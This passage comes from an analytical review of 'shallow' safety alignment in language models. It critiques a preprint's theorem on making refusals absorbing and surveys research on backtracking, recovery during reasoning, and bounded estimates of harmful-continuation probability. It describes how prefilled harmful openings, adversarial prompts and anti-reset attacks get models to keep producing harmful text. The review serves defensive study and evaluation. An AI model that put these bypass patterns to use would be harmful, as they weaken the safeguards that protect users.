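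Any state containing a refusal phrase is assumed to move to itself with probability 1. After refusing, the model "either terminates or is forced to remain" in refusal. Without some assumption of this kind, endless generation would reach harm with probability 1. For example, suppose that at each step ordinary text turns into a refusal with probability 0.2, turns harmful with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays ordinary. If refusal is absorbing, Q is 0.75 and the formula gives a probability of harm of (1 − 0.75)^-1 × 0.05 = 0.2. If refusals can return to ordinary text with any probability above zero and generation never ends, the probability of harm is 1.

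There is some reason to think that refusals persist. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) draws on the work of Qi and colleagues to argue that even a model with no safety training tends to keep refusing once its answer starts with a refusal. The same tendency makes a model less safe when its answer starts with harmful text. How often answers change course has to be measured. The theorem is instead meant to show that training can make refusal arbitrarily persistent.

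### The theorem and its example

Kao and colleagues describe fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, as a change to the transition matrix:

Q_t = Q_0 + α γ^t B.

Here t counts training steps, not tokens. Q_0 is the matrix before fine-tuning, α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The matrix B has a positive entry for staying in the refusal state r and negative entries for leaving it for any other state s. For a tolerance δ, the theorem has two conditions:

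- the number of training steps T exceeds log(δ(1 − γ)) / log γ − 1;
- α exceeds max |Q_0(r,s)| (1 − γ) / min(B(r,r), −B(r,s)).

Refusal is then "δ-absorbing", meaning that the chance of staying in it is at least 1 − δ and the chance of moving to any other given state is at most δ.

In the two-state example, refusal stays refusal with probability 0.7 and becomes ordinary text with probability 0.3. Ordinary text becomes refusal with probability 0.2 and stays ordinary with probability 0.8. The entries of B are +1 for staying in refusal, −1 for leaving it, and 0 in the row for ordinary text. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the first condition requires more than 64.56 steps, so Kao and colleagues use 65. The second requires a rate above 0.08, and they use 0.081. They conclude that the chance of staying in refusal is then approximately 1.

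The formula for Q_t does not give that result. At step 65 it adds 0.081 × 0.9^65, or about 0.0001, to the original 0.7. The discount factor makes the change fade, so the matrix returns to its original values.

The proof instead adds up the changes from all the steps. The entry for staying in refusal is then 0.7 + 0.081 × 9.99, or about 1.51, and the entry for leaving is about −0.51, so neither is a probability. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that large T causes this problem and fix it with a separate procedure, which sets negative entries to zero and divides each row by its sum. This procedure, which is not part of the theorem, makes the chance of staying in refusal exactly 1. The 65 steps are also unnecessary, because the running total passes 1 with its fifth term. The condition on T only ensures that a geometric series is close to its limit.

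The detailed proof in the appendix avoids this overshoot by setting the learning rate to one exact value. In the example that value is 0.03, and the chance of staying in refusal after 65 steps is 0.9997 without any correction. However, the theorem requires a rate above 0.08, which excludes every rate that gives the promised result at 65 steps without the correction, since those rates all lie between about 0.029 and 0.031.

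In a sound version, each training step removes a fixed fraction λ of the chance of leaving refusal. After T steps that chance is 0.3 × (1 − λ)^T, and with λ = 0.1 it falls below 0.01 after 33 steps. The preprint's simulation of a four-state chain may work like this. Kao and colleagues set γ to 1, a value the theorem excludes, and applied biases of 0.1. The chance of leaving refusal fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01 over 50 steps. Adding 0.1 to the entry for staying and rescaling the row after every step would divide the chance of leaving by 1.1 each time, which gives 0.006 after 50 steps. But this version assumes what it was meant to prove, that training keeps making refusals harder to leave.

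Even a correct proof would show only that refusal is nearly absorbing. If δ is 0.01 and each step is a token, a refusal lasts 100 tokens on average, and 63% of refusals break down within 100 tokens unless the answer ends first.

### Whether fine-tuning changes the matrix this way

The preprint assumes that fine-tuning is equivalent to an iterative update of the transition matrix. This is obvious in the loose sense that changing the model's weights changes its token probabilities, but the theorem also requires every step to push the probabilities in the same direction B, by amounts that shrink at a fixed rate. Kao and colleagues do not test this condition on a language model. They note in an appendix that all the rows depend on the same network weights, so a real update can't change the refusal row alone.

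Adding to a probability is also an unnatural way to change a language model's output. The network computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, so training changes the probabilities through the scores. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derived the effect of a training objective that rewards the model for starting a refusal partway through a harmful text. In the idealised optimum, the reward adds a constant to the log-odds of a refusal token, which is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the total probability of all other tokens. If the chance of staying in refusal responded the same way, raising it from 0.7 to 0.99 would take a shift of 3.75, and no finite shift would raise it to exactly 1.

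Young also explains why ordinary safety training may have little effect late in an answer. When training minimises expected harm, the pressure on a token depends on how much the choice of that token changes the martingale h, the expected harm given the text so far. Once the first tokens have settled whether the answer is harmful, later tokens don't change h, so training puts no pressure on them. Similarly, as leaving a refusal becomes less likely to end in harm, there is less pressure to prevent it. The result doesn't directly cover the fine-tuning that Kao and colleagues carried out, which imitates example answers token by token, but it does show that a constant push in direction B is not a safe default assumption. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues likewise report in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that safety training changes early positions most and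 later ones very little.

### Staying in refusal and getting there

The main problem in shallow alignment is that the model fails to switch to refusal once a harmful answer is under way. The theorem does not address this problem, because it concerns only the probability of staying in a refusal that has already begun. In the two-state example, training leaves the probability of moving from ordinary text to refusal unchanged at 0.2. In the earlier example with a risk of 0.2, refusal was already perfectly absorbing, so further training of the refusal row could not lower the risk.

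Refusal can become absorbing and yet be unreachable from ordinary states, as an example in the preprint shows. Kao and colleagues propose "cyclic" training data, in which the refusal phrase rotates through different positions in the answer, and they model this by permuting the entries of B from step to step. In their example, which has one refusal state and two ordinary ones, refusal becomes absorbing after three steps. But the chances of moving to refusal from the two ordinary states fall from 0.1 and 0.2 to zero, so a text that starts in an ordinary state would never be refused. Kao and colleagues warn that the method makes ordinary states absorbing and may harm the model's usefulness, and they advise stopping early. The rotation has no effect in the example, because the chosen B is the same under every permutation.

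Safety depth has a similar problem. Kao and colleagues define it as an output position at which the model refuses, and they use r for both that position and the refusal state. But a huge number of prefixes contain a refusal at, say, the seventh position, and none of them can recur. A probability of 0.7 for staying in r therefore makes sense only if r is a lumped group of all refusing texts, which has no position.

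A corollary defines the best depth as the largest r that meets the theorem's conditions. In its example, refusal states 1 and 2 stay put with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, and they require learning rates above 0.06 and 0.08. This is backwards, because the state that was already harder to leave needs the higher rate. At a rate of 0.075 and 70 steps, only state 1 qualifies, so the best depth is 1. But applying the preprint's correction procedure to these numbers makes both states exactly absorbing, so the supposed limit on depth disappears. Kao and colleagues don't calculate a best depth for any of the language models they trained.

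### The experiments on language models

The preprint's experiments do not depend on the theorem. Kao and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, Google's Gemma 2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 100 harmful instructions. An uncensored model wrote the answers, and the researchers inserted the phrase "I cannot" at the beginning (shallow), at the seventh position (deep), or at regular intervals throughout (cyclic). They then tested the models on 330 other harmful instructions in 11 categories. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored each text from 0 (completely unsafe) to 1 (completely safe).

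| Model | Not aligned | Shallow | Deep | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Phi-2 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The four columns rank in the same order in every category for every model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Moving the phrase from the first position to the seventh raised the average score by 0.04 to 0.06. Repeating it throughout the answer raised the score by another 0.11 to 0.15, but also changed both the number of refusal phrases and their positions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

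It is less clear that the answers became safer. The judge is instructed to assess whether a text "could be used to jailbreak language models or cause harm", a criterion that suits prompts better than answers. The preprint reports no comparison with human labels. A model trained on answers full of "I cannot" will probably write the phrase more often, and a small judge may give better scores to answers that contain it, even when the rest of the answer is harmful. Scoring the same answers again with the phrase removed would test this. The scores are also not hitting probabilities, so an average of 0.62 does not mean that 62% of answers were harmless.

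The cyclic data also conflict with the theory's assumption that an answer never leaves the refusal state once it enters. In these data, refusal phrases appear at regular intervals and more text follows each one, so the method with the best scores repeatedly trains the model to move on from a refusal.

### Combining several models

Kao and colleagues also argue that several models with shallow alignment can substitute for one with deep alignment. Whether this is true depends on how one combines them. Under the "union" rule, the group fails if any of its W models produces harmful text, so to keep the group's risk within a target ε, each model's risk may be at most ε/W. With five models and a target of 10%, each model must stay within 2%, which is harder than keeping a single model within 10%. Averaging the models also requires a stricter condition than using a single model.

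Majority voting can help. If five models fail independently, each can fail about 24% of the time and a majority will still fail less than 10% of the time. The preprint's formula uses a looser inequality and allows each model a risk of only 2% for the same target. With three models, the formula gives a negative limit, which no model could meet. Independence is also doubtful, since models trained on the same 100 instructions are likely to fail on the same prompts.

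In a simulation, the researchers trained five small Markov chains to a risk of 2% each and found that the maximum, mean and median of the five all met the overall 10% target. This result was almost guaranteed, because any chain that met its own 2% target also met the 10% target.

The test on language models compared the combined scores of three shallow models with the scores of the deep version of Qwen. They clustered between 0.9 and 1.0 under all three combining rules, while the deep model scored lower and varied more. The combined scores are hard to reconcile with the table, where the shallow versions of the three models average 0.42, 0.43 and 0.45. If these are the models in the group, averaging their scores should give about 0.43. The preprint does not explain the difference, and until someone does, the result is weak evidence that combining models works.

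### Ending the answer at a refusal

A developer can make refusal absorbing without proving a theorem about training. A program outside the model can watch for a refusal and end the answer as soon as the refusal is complete, so no later token can make the answer harmful. Forcing the model to finish with a fixed, harmless text would have the same effect.

This covers only the refusals the program recognises. A list of phrases would miss unusual wordings and cut off harmless stories in which a character says "I cannot". Stopping early also removes useful text that often follows a refusal, such as an explanation or a safer alternative. The guarantee lasts for only one answer, since the user can send another message and start the chain again.

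The benefit of ending an answer at its first refusal depends on how often refusals break down. In the earlier example, ordinary text turns into a refusal with probability 0.2 and turns harmful with probability 0.05. If at each step a refusal returns to ordinary text with probability 0.01 and ends the answer with probability 0.04, one refusal in five breaks down before the answer ends, and the overall risk of harmful text is 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24. Ending every answer at its first refusal lowers the risk to 0.20. Also doubling the probability that ordinary text turns into a refusal, to 0.4, lowers it to 0.11.

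Some later work therefore tries to make refusals start more often. *Any-Depth Alignment*, for example, describes a method meant to trigger refusals at any point in an answer while the model is running, instead of training for one chosen depth. Young's training objective has the same aim. If a model would begin a refusal with probability 0.001 at some point in a harmful text, adding 5 to the log-odds raises this to about 0.13. But Young counts single tokens such as "I" and "Sorry" as signs of a refusal, and harmful answers can contain them too.

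## Whether a harmful answer turns back

Even if refusals were permanent, some answers would turn harmful before any refusal. The model may then continue, stop, correct itself or refuse. How often it turns back is a separate question from how often its answers turn harmful.

### A chain that can leave harmful text

To allow returns in the three-group example, suppose that after a harmful sentence the text becomes neutral again with probability 0.2 and the answer ends with probability 0.8. As before, after a neutral sentence the text turns harmful with probability 0.01 and the answer ends with probability 0.09.

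Returns leave the chance that an answer is ever harmful at 0.10. Let e be the chance that an answer now in neutral text will end in harmful text. Then

e = 0.90e + 0.01 × (0.8 + 0.2e),

which gives e = 0.008/0.098, or about 0.082. The reduction is slightly less than a fifth because an answer that has returned to neutral text can turn harmful again. If the return chance were 0.9, e would fall to 0.011.

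The type of harm determines which number matters. The relevant figure is 0.10 for harm that can't be undone, such as revealing someone's home address or an irreversible action by an AI agent. For an insult or a false medical claim, 0.082 is the better guide if the user reads to the end, because an apology or correction can largely undo the harm.

If the software briefly holds text back, it can delete a harmful passage before the user sees it, even though the chain has already visited a harmful state. Measured return rates also depend on how much of the answer the judge reads. If an answer gives dangerous instructions and then refuses, a judge that reads the whole answer may still label it harmful, while one that reads only the last paragraph would label it harmless.

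### Safety training on the first tokens

In 2024, Qi and colleagues gave the best-known evidence that models of that time rarely turned back once they had begun a harmful answer. They compared the token probabilities of models before and after safety training on 330 harmful answers, and found that the training mainly changed the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of harmful requests. The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When its answers were started with a refusal phrase, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

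The researchers also gave the chat model the opening of a harmful answer and let it continue. The share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to 42.1% with 5 supplied tokens and 57.0% with 40. Five tokens are often too few to contain anything harmful, so some of the remaining answers are refusals that came before any harm rather than returns from it.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for this weakness. People who write training examples don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

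To train the chat model to refuse even after starting a harmful answer, they fine-tuned it on 256 harmful requests. Half of the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its usefulness. After this training, the share of harmful answers was 2.8% with 5 supplied tokens and 4.5% with 40. Quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older reference model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

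*Any-Depth Alignment* tested much longer harmful starts and counted how often a refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, Google's Gemma 2 9B refused in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four sets of requests. A version with the training that Qi and colleagues proposed refused in 47% to 61%. If the chance of refusing were the same at every token, a rate of 55% within 50 tokens would mean about 1.6% per token, and the model would write about 60 more tokens on average before refusing. Fifty steps of ordinary instruction training then reduced this version's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

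*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes pausing the model at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and inserting the marker that normally opens its turn in a conversation. The software then generates up to 20 more tokens, and if they contain a refusal, it shows the refusal and ends the answer. On the same Gemma model and the same 500-token starts, this gave refusal rates of 79% to 94%. A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the inserted marker. It stopped at least 99.7% of the harmful texts and added about 25 milliseconds per check. In this version an outside program ends the answer, so the result does not show that the model itself would turn back. The paper acknowledges that a few harmful tokens may reach the user before the cutoff. With a check every 100 tokens, that could be nearly 100 tokens unless the software holds the text back.

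*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of a harmful answer. With a staged training schedule, the average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This is good evidence that safety training can now reach further into an answer. But suppression doesn't measure how often a harmful answer turns back, because the model may replace one harmful token with another.

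### Discarding a harmful passage

When a model writes a harmful passage and then refuses, the passage stays in the answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a special reset token after such a passage and then write a new answer. The software shows the user only the text after the reset. The harmful passage stays in the model's context as part of the prefix, where it may help the model write a safer reply.

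The researchers trained the model in two stages. They first showed it harmful openings followed by a reset and a safe reply, without training it to produce the openings. They then used pairs of answers to teach it to prefer a reset after harmful text and to avoid one after harmless text. The second stage was essential, since Meta's Llama 3 8B reset 0.2% of its answers to the safety test prompts after the first stage and 49.9% after both.

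With both stages, 1.5% of Llama's final answers were harmful, compared with 5.2% for a model with the same training but no resets. For Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. Llama reset far more answers than would otherwise have been harmful, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that some resets discard harmless text. On the safety prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. On ordinary tasks, the models almost never reset, so the slowdown was negligible.

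Resets were most common when the researchers supplied a compliant opening, occurring in 92.7% of Gemma's answers and 98.9% of Llama's. The rates ranged from 23.5% to 84.5% when an automated search wrote the prompts to provoke harmful text, and were about 35% under an attack designed to prevent resets. These rates include answers that never turned harmful, so a low rate does not prove that the model failed to turn back. The share of harmful final answers, which is easier to interpret, was 11.6% for Gemma and 2.6% for Llama with a supplied opening, but between 16.5% and 60% with the search-written prompts. A lumped chain with one return probability for all harmful text could not represent this difference.

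Discarding the whole answer is wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore trains the model to go back to any point in its answer and replace only the harmful part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the procedure. Its model outputs the type of violation and the number of latest tokens to withdraw, then continues the answer from where those tokens began. The software removes the tokens from the user's view, although they stay in the model's context. A small buffer delays the output so that the software can remove them before the user reads them. This works only if the buffer is at least as long as the withdrawn passage.

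The quality of the training data made a large difference. When Sel and colleagues trained a model on data made with the older method, a stronger model preferred its answers to a standard model's in only 28.2% of comparisons. They then made new examples by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so that the original text supplied the correct continuation. Training on these examples raised the figure to 49.4%.

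They also used reinforcement learning, with another model as the judge. An answer gains 1 point if it contains no harmful text, or if the model withdraws a harmful passage and replaces it well. It loses 1 point if the model leaves a harmful passage in place, 0.5 for an unnecessary withdrawal, and 0.2 for a failed correction. Because clean answers and successful corrections score the same, the training penalises harm that remains in the visible text, but not harm that the model wrote and then removed. It therefore lowers the chance that an answer ends up harmful more directly than the chance that it is harmful at any point.

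When a harmful passage was inserted midway through an answer, standard models of five sizes gave harmful answers in 68% to 81% of cases. The full method reduced this to 3–7%. Training on the new examples alone reduced it to 3–6%, so the reinforcement learning did not appear to help in this test.

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) achieves something similar without retraining. At intervals, the software prompts the model to classify its partial answer as harmful or harmless. If the answer is harmful, the software resamples from the last harmless checkpoint or gives a safe fallback answer. The benefit of resampling depends on how often the check misses harm. Suppose half of all continuations from a checkpoint are harmful, the check misses one in ten of these, and it never flags harmless text. On each attempt, harm gets through with probability 0.05 and the software tries again with probability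 0.45. The chance that harm eventually gets through is 0.05/(1 − 0.45), or about 9%. More attempts can't reduce this, because every attempt starts from the same prefix with the same probabilities.

### Recovery during reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before their final answer, and many products hide some or all of it. If the reasoning turns harmful but the final answer is harmless, the model has turned back before the user saw anything. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which the reasoning was safe less often than the final answer, so some returns do happen. The same studies found that unsafe reasoning was the main cause of unsafe answers.

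Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested how strongly the start of a model's reasoning affects the safety of its answer. They gave models the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning about a harmful request. For two models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model, the share of safe answers fell from 58% to 45% and from 69% to 49%.

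They then trained the same two models with reinforcement learning in which half of the safety prompts came with flawed reasoning. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to abandon the flawed reasoning to earn it. After this training, the models answered safely in 98% to 99% of cases with a harmful start, compared with 79% to 81% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The number of tokens per answer stayed about the same. When the researchers restarted one model's reasoning from the flawed text three times in a row, it still answered safely in 97% of cases.

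When every safety prompt came with flawed reasoning, the model did not learn to begin safely by itself, and its results were worse than when only a moderate share of the prompts did. Supplying safe reasoning was worse than supplying none, because the model could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning and never had to correct anything.

In this method, the harmful reasoning comes from other models, whereas *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own mistakes. A classifier checks the reasoning token by token and cuts it where it first turns harmful. During training, the model continues from that point and is rewarded if its final answer is safe. For harmless requests, the reward requires a helpful answer, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

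The researchers supplied harmful reasoning that models had produced in response to disguised harmful requests, then measured how often the final answer was safe. The table shows the share of safe answers when the supplied reasoning was 50 tokens long and when it was complete.

| Model | 50 tokens, original model | 50 tokens, after training | Complete, original model | Complete, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
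| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.7% | 74.8% | 8.4% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% | 82.1% | 13.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.5% | 87.7% | 2.8% | 81.1% |

Training greatly raised the return rate at both lengths, but for the two DeepSeek models the rate was much lower after complete harmful reasoning than after 50 tokens. The percentages are consistent with samples of 106 to 131 texts per model, so differences of a few points mean little. When harm entered the supplied reasoning gradually, the trained DeepSeek models gave safe answers in only 23.5% and 37% of cases, and the original models gave none.

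*Self-ReSET* also includes a reimplementation of the method of Peng and colleagues, whose code was not yet public. With this reimplementation, the Llama-based model gave safe answers in 72.4% of cases after 50 tokens and 40.7% after complete harmful reasoning, whereas Peng and colleagues reported 98.7% for the same model. The two tests used different requests, sources of harmful reasoning and judges, and the reimplementation may differ from the original. Whatever caused the gap, a return rate measured on one set of harmful prefixes does not reliably predict the rate on another.

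Classifier errors also affect these estimates. In a check on 2,935 partial texts, 94.2% of the classifier's warnings were correct, but it missed 904 harmful texts and wrongly flagged 104 harmless ones. These figures imply that it missed about 35% of the harmful texts and flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. The share of correct warnings was high largely because nearly nine-tenths of the sample was harmful. False alarms can inflate a recovery rate, because wrongly flagged reasoning that leads to a harmless answer counts as a recovery.

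A typical training run took about 150 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips. The trained models complied with 96% to 98% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and their mathematics scores did not fall noticeably. After training, the method needs no classifier, unlike the methods that check the text at intervals as the model answers.

### Corrections across turns

A user can also ask the model to correct an answer it has already finished. *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (2023) tested this with toxic text. After one request to rewrite the text without toxic content, the average toxicity score fell from 0.31 to 0.18 in one setting and from 0.27 to 0.17 in another. In one example the score was still above 0.7 after seven requests. This is direct evidence about a type of harm, but average scores don't show how many texts went from harmful to harmless.

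He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, fitted a Markov chain to changes in both directions, although for accuracy and not harm. They asked models multiple-choice questions and then repeated a follow-up such as "Think again" or "You are wrong" for nine more turns. The chain has two states, right and wrong. If p is the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn and r is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, the accuracy a changes from one turn to the next according to

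a_next = (1 − p)a + r(1 − a).

In the long run it approaches r/(p + r).

He and colleagues estimated p and r from 80% of the questions and predicted the accuracy on the rest. For mathematics questions with "Think again", the prediction at turn 10 was off by 0.38% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and by 3.76% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, presumably in percentage points. Gemini's accuracy fell by at most 10.6 points over the conversation, so an error of 3.76 is sizable. But the test set had only about 600 questions, so chance alone would move the measured accuracy by about 2 points. The paper gives no error bars, so we can't conclude from these two figures that the chain fits one model better than the other.

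The follow-ups had an effect. When the researchers repeated 500 questions to Gemini without the follow-ups, its accuracy varied by only 0.2% to 2.8% across turns. The models ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to make each answer deterministic. The probabilities p and r therefore mostly describe differences between questions, rather than the chance that the same question would get a different answer if asked again.

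A chain can predict average accuracy well and still mispredict how many questions ever get a wrong answer. Suppose a model always answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses afresh at every turn on the other 10%, with an even chance of being right. Its accuracy is 95% at every turn, and a two-state chain fitted to its answers predicts exactly that. But the chain also predicts that 25% of questions will get a wrong answer within ten turns, when the true figure is 10%, because it treats all right answers alike, although only the guessed ones can change. The same error could occur with harm if a few prompts produce nearly all the harmful text. A good fit to the share of texts that are harmful at each turn would not validate a prediction of how many are ever harmful.

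The study's method applies to harmful text more readily than its numbers do. Researchers could label each turn harmful or harmless, estimate the chances of moving from each label to the other, and test the predictions on new conversations. But a user who wants dangerous instructions has no reason to ask the model to reconsider, unlike a user who wants a correct answer. Safety training also acts specifically on refusals, and how readily a model revises a mathematics answer does not show how readily it would abandon a harmful one.

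## Adding up harmful continuations in part of the prefix tree

The whole prefix tree is far too large to explore, but exploring a small part of it can give a lower bound on the hitting probability. If a program finds some harmful texts and computes the probability of each, the hitting probability must be at least the sum of these probabilities. Unlike a bound from sampled answers, this lower bound has no statistical error.

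### Harmful, harmless and unknown mass

Expanding a prefix means running the model on it once and recording the probability of each possible next token. A program that starts at the prompt and expands some prefixes builds a partial tree, whose leaves are the prefixes it has not expanded. Every complete answer passes through exactly one leaf, so the probabilities of the leaves add up to 1.

Let H be the total probability, or mass, of the leaves already known to count as harmful. Let S be the mass of the leaves known to count as harmless, and U the mass of all the others, whose outcome is unknown. The hitting probability h then satisfies

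H ≤ h ≤ H + U.

The lower end holds because the harmful leaves are separate events and each contributes its full probability to h. h reaches the upper end if every unknown text turns out harmful. The upper end equals 1 − S because the three masses add up to 1.

Suppose the probability is 0.90 that the model opens with a refusal, 0.06 that it opens with a compliant phrase, and 0.04 that it opens with one of thousands of other tokens. The program ignores those other tokens. Of the 0.90 for refusals, it finds 0.88 harmless and abandons 0.02. Of the 0.06 for compliant phrases, it finds 0.03 harmful and 0.02 harmless, and abandons 0.01. H is then 0.03 and U is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07, so h lies between 0.03 and 0.10.

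If every continuation of a harmful text also counts as harmful, a leaf belongs in H as soon as the judge flags it. If the judge can change its verdict as the text continues, a flagged leaf belongs in H only once the text has ended or reached the horizon. In both cases, a harmless leaf belongs in S only at that point, since later tokens could still make it harmful. If the judge mistakes a common refusal for harm, the harmful total will include that refusal's probability even when the arithmetic is exact.

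Engineers have long used the same bracket for other Markov chains. *STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) presents a program for chains with infinitely many states, such as models of chemical reactions in a cell. The program stops exploring a path once its estimated probability falls below a threshold, and sends everything beyond that point to a single absorbing state, whose mass is U. In one test, which estimated the chance that a genetic switch flips by mistake, a threshold of 10^-3 gave a bracket from 0 to 0.70, too wide to be useful. A threshold of 10^-9 narrowed it to between 0.0131 and 0.0136, using only about 4,800 states.

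This small number of states was enough because many different sequences of reactions lead to the same numbers of molecules, so their probabilities add up in one state. In a prefix tree, different token sequences never lead to the same state, so each prefix's probability is divided among its continuations and never recombined.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies this kind of truncation to language models. (PCTL is a formal language for questions such as how likely a chain is to reach a given kind of state.) At each prefix, the program keeps the most probable next tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share α or it has kept k tokens. The remaining probability goes to an absorbing state. Rescaling the kept tokens' probabilities to add up to 1 would inflate them, and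 H would no longer be a lower bound for the original model.

Gross and colleagues measured gendered words, sentiment, readability and similarity to a copyrighted text over horizons of 2 to 10 tokens. In one of the largest cases, they followed Mistral-7B for five tokens with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The chain had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. Even if the limit of 15 tokens per step never excluded a token needed to reach α, α = 0.8 guarantees coverage of only 0.8^5, or 33%, of the probability. The computed 3.7% chance of text leaning towards male terms is therefore a lower bound, and the true chance could be as high as about 70%.

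They also tested how much the truncation changes a result. For two tokens from Google's Gemma 2B, lowering k from 32,000 to 9 cut the number of states from 9,637 to 499. The measured probability fell from 0.005 to 0.004, a drop that is small in absolute terms but about a fifth of the original value.

Kapoor and colleagues use the same truncation to measure harm, in a method they call bounded continuation analysis. They call the absorbing state for discarded text "unknown". Their program runs the model on all prefixes of the same length in one round, so the number of rounds grows with the length of the text, not with the number of prefixes. A language model then labels the leaves, and the program adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

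Kapoor and colleagues tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Under greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at every step, none of the models gave a harmful answer to any request. The models' bounded harmful mass still differed by a factor of about 100.

| Model | Harmful greedy answers | Bounded harmful mass |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 |
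| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 |

These figures are presumably averages over the 100 requests. They don't conflict with the greedy results, because greedy decoding tests only one path through the tree.

### What two branches and eight tokens cover

The settings behind these results appear to be α = 0.99, at most two branches per prefix, and a horizon of eight tokens, so the tree has at most 2^8 = 256 leaves. If the kept tokens hold at least 99% of the probability at every step, the tree covers at least 0.99^8, or about 92%, of the probability, and the unknown mass is at most 8%. The average for Mistral-7B would then lie between 0.21 and 0.29, and the averages for the other three models would be at most 0.09, so Mistral-7B would certainly be the riskiest of the four by this judge's labels.

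Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the branching limit stops the program from adding tokens before their total probability reaches 99%. With a limit of two, this happens whenever the two most probable tokens have a combined probability below 99%. Coverage then falls quickly as continuations get longer.

| Share held by the top two tokens at every step | Covered after 8 tokens | Unknown |
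|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 8% |
| 97% | 78% | 22% |
| 95% | 66% | 34% |
| 90% | 43% | 57% |
| 80% | 17% | 83% |

The bracket places Mistral-7B above the other models only if their unknown mass is below about 0.207, which requires the top two tokens to hold about 97% of the probability at a typical step. Kapoor and colleagues do not report the unknown mass, although their program could calculate it with almost no extra computation. Without it, the upper ends of the brackets are missing, so the ranking is plausible but unproven.

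Other measurements do not establish how much probability the top two tokens cover. On 153 general prompts, Gross and colleagues found that the three most probable tokens held more than 90% of the probability on average for Gemma models, and less for Llama 2 7B. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a "branching factor", the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual distribution. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests lowered the branching factor at the start of an answer from about 12 to 1.2 in some cases.

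Two branches may cover less of the probability than a branching factor of 1.2 suggests, because Yang and colleagues calculated that figure after discarding the least likely tokens and keeping 90% of the probability. A step at which one token has 90% and hundreds of others share the rest would count as a branching factor of 1. Two branches might cover only 91% at such a step, and after eight such steps more than half the probability mass would be unknown. The real coverage may be better, because refusals of dangerous requests are probably more predictable than ordinary text.

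The branching limit is most likely to cause the program to miss harm in well-trained models. Suppose the two most probable first tokens both begin refusals and a compliant opening comes third, with a probability of 2%. The program sends the compliant opening and everything after it to the unknown state. H could then be zero even if the true risk is nearly 2%.

A separate problem is that the horizon of eight tokens is only about six words, which is enough to refuse or agree but rarely enough to convey anything dangerous. The judge's label is therefore a prediction of how the answer will continue, and an answer that opens by agreeing may continue with harmless generalities or a late refusal. The 0.211 for Mistral-7B is a lower bound on the chance that the judge labels the first eight tokens harmful, not on the chance that the full answer is harmful.

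Judge errors could also explain the smallest figures. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless opening that a model has a 40% chance of giving in response to one of the 100 requests, the average rises by 0.004, which is the whole figure for each Qwen model.

Kapoor and colleagues checked their measure against full answers. For each model, they sampled 100 answers to each of 540 prompts (30 requests, each in 18 adversarial wordings). A different classifier labelled the answers. The rank correlation between bounded harmful mass and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The association remained after they allowed for differences between requests and between wordings.

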